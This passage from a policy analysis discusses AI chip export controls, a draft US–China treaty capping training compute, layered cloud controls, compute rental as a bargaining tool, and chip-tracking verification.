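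Such an agreement could appeal to the Emirates or Brazil, which have no other comparable supplier. It would also give them a published standard to meet instead of a separate negotiation with Washington. China could refuse and continue to develop its own chips, much as a country with its own uranium and reactors has less need of the benefits of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It is also doubtful that the United States would keep its side of the agreement. Washington has rejected international regulation of AI, and it would have to refuse chips to a friendly country that failed certification and sell them to an unfriendly one that passed.

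**The draft agreement of November 2025** goes much further. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task, to cause human extinction if developers build it with anything like current methods. Under their draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop development towards superintelligence. The agreement would ban training runs of more than 10^24 calculations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. The November 2026 rule on remote access starts at about 750 H100-equivalents.

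The limit of 16 follows from how slowly so few chips work. An H100 performs about 2 × 10^15 calculations a second on 8-bit numbers. If training achieves half of that, 16 chips perform about 1.6 × 10^16 a second, and a banned run would take

10^24 / (1.6 × 10^16) ≈ 6.3 × 10^7 seconds

or two years. They could pass the lower threshold in about a week, so for smaller runs the agreement would have to rely more on whistleblowers and the law.

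A larger hidden stock would be much more dangerous. If China concealed 1 percent of the 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside the country, those 18,000 chips could complete the banned run in about 16 hours. If the United States hid the same share of its chips, it could finish even sooner. Scher and colleagues therefore reject voluntary registration, because each government would assume that the other was hiding chips. They also say that training a model of a given ability takes about a third as much computation each year as it did the year before. After two years, a run of 10^24 operations could produce a model that would now take 9 × 10^24, more than twice what they estimate DeepSeek used for its R1 model. The draft therefore restricts research on better training methods as well as computing power.

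The conditions for leverage don't fit this proposal well, because each country would restrain its own programme in return for the other doing the same. The ability to retaliate equally weakens a threat, but it would help here, since either country could resume its programme if the other cheated. The obstacle is that both governments would have to fear superintelligence more than they fear losing to each other. The draft acknowledges that the political will does not exist and suggests starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. The incident channel of September 2026 is at most a very early step of that kind.

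Chatham House proposes **layered controls** instead of relying on chip controls alone. The United States and its partners would limit the computing power available for training, restrict who can use finished models and on what scale, and check the identity of cloud customers. A Chinese company would then have to evade three barriers instead of one. Allies would have to apply the same rules, or companies would move to the country with the weakest ones. Even then, nobody can control how people use an open-weight model once they have downloaded it.

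Chatham House does not propose offering any of this to Beijing, so its plan is a way to deny access. But controlling the layers separately would give US negotiators smaller concessions to offer. For example, Washington could allow a Chinese company enough foreign computing power to serve its customers but not enough to train a leading model. Today, a licence to sell chips usually permits both uses.

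**Renting out computing power** would reduce the problem that buyers keep their chips when a bargain ends. Suppose a chip is useful for five years and the bargain collapses after six months. A Chinese company that bought the chip would still have it for 54 of its 60 useful months, or 90 percent. A company that rented it would keep the models it had already trained but get no more computing time. The data centre's operator can also see how many chips each customer uses and for how long, so the amount of use is much easier to check than after a sale.

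Beijing can also stop mineral shipments by withholding export licences. The two governments could therefore exchange a month of computing power for a month of rare earth shipments, and neither would have to trust the other for long. BIS could use its remote access licences for this, and CBS News reports that Nvidia now supports a law that would give those licences a firmer legal basis.

Renting meets the first two conditions for leverage better than selling the H200 did. The overseas data centres have chips that Huawei cannot match, and Chinese companies have already built their plans around them. Renting also leaves those companies more exposed than owning chips in their own buildings, because they could lose their computing power overnight. That appeals to Washington but is a drawback for Beijing, which limited H200 imports to protect Huawei and may be no keener on rentals. Beijing could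 also object to sending Chinese data abroad. Washington would have to accept that Chinese developers could train better models on American chips and keep those models after the rental stopped.

### Does tracking replace export controls or depend on them?

Agreements to track chips mostly depend on export controls. A Malaysian company would let inspectors count its chips because it could lose access to new ones if it refused. If anyone could buy AI chips freely, the US would have to offer another reward for cooperating. Even the agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted keeps export controls on chips and chipmaking machines for countries that stay outside it.

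Controls on chipmaking machines also help by limiting the number of companies that can make advanced chips. Tracking is practical because there are so few of them, and a registry becomes less useful with every new maker that stays out of it. But the controls encourage China to create such makers. As with the satellite rules of 1998, a tracking requirement could also give foreign manufacturers a selling point, because they could offer chips that Washington cannot track. That risk will grow once Huawei has more chips to export.

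Tracking could still make some controls easier to trade. In the earlier worked example, a 60 percent chance of delivery ruled out a deal, because relief was worth 24 to China and cost the United States 30. Suppose reliable checks on use lowered the danger to the United States so that the cost fell to 20. A deal would then be possible. But if Beijing's dislike of the checks reduced the full value of relief from 40 to 32, relief would be worth only

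0.6 × 32 = 19.2

and the deal would fail again. The design of the checks therefore matters. Inspection by a body that both governments trusted might lower the American cost almost as much as American software would, and reduce the value to China by less. No such body exists.

The United States can test how well the methods work without China's agreement. Avellar points out that checks on exports would also test the methods that a later international agreement would need. Singapore would be a sensible place to start, since its government is already discussing enforcement with the United States. A trial there could compare signal delays with physical counts and measure how often an honest operator triggers a false alarm. It could also let outside experts try to cheat, which would give both governments better evidence than assurances from Nvidia or its critics.
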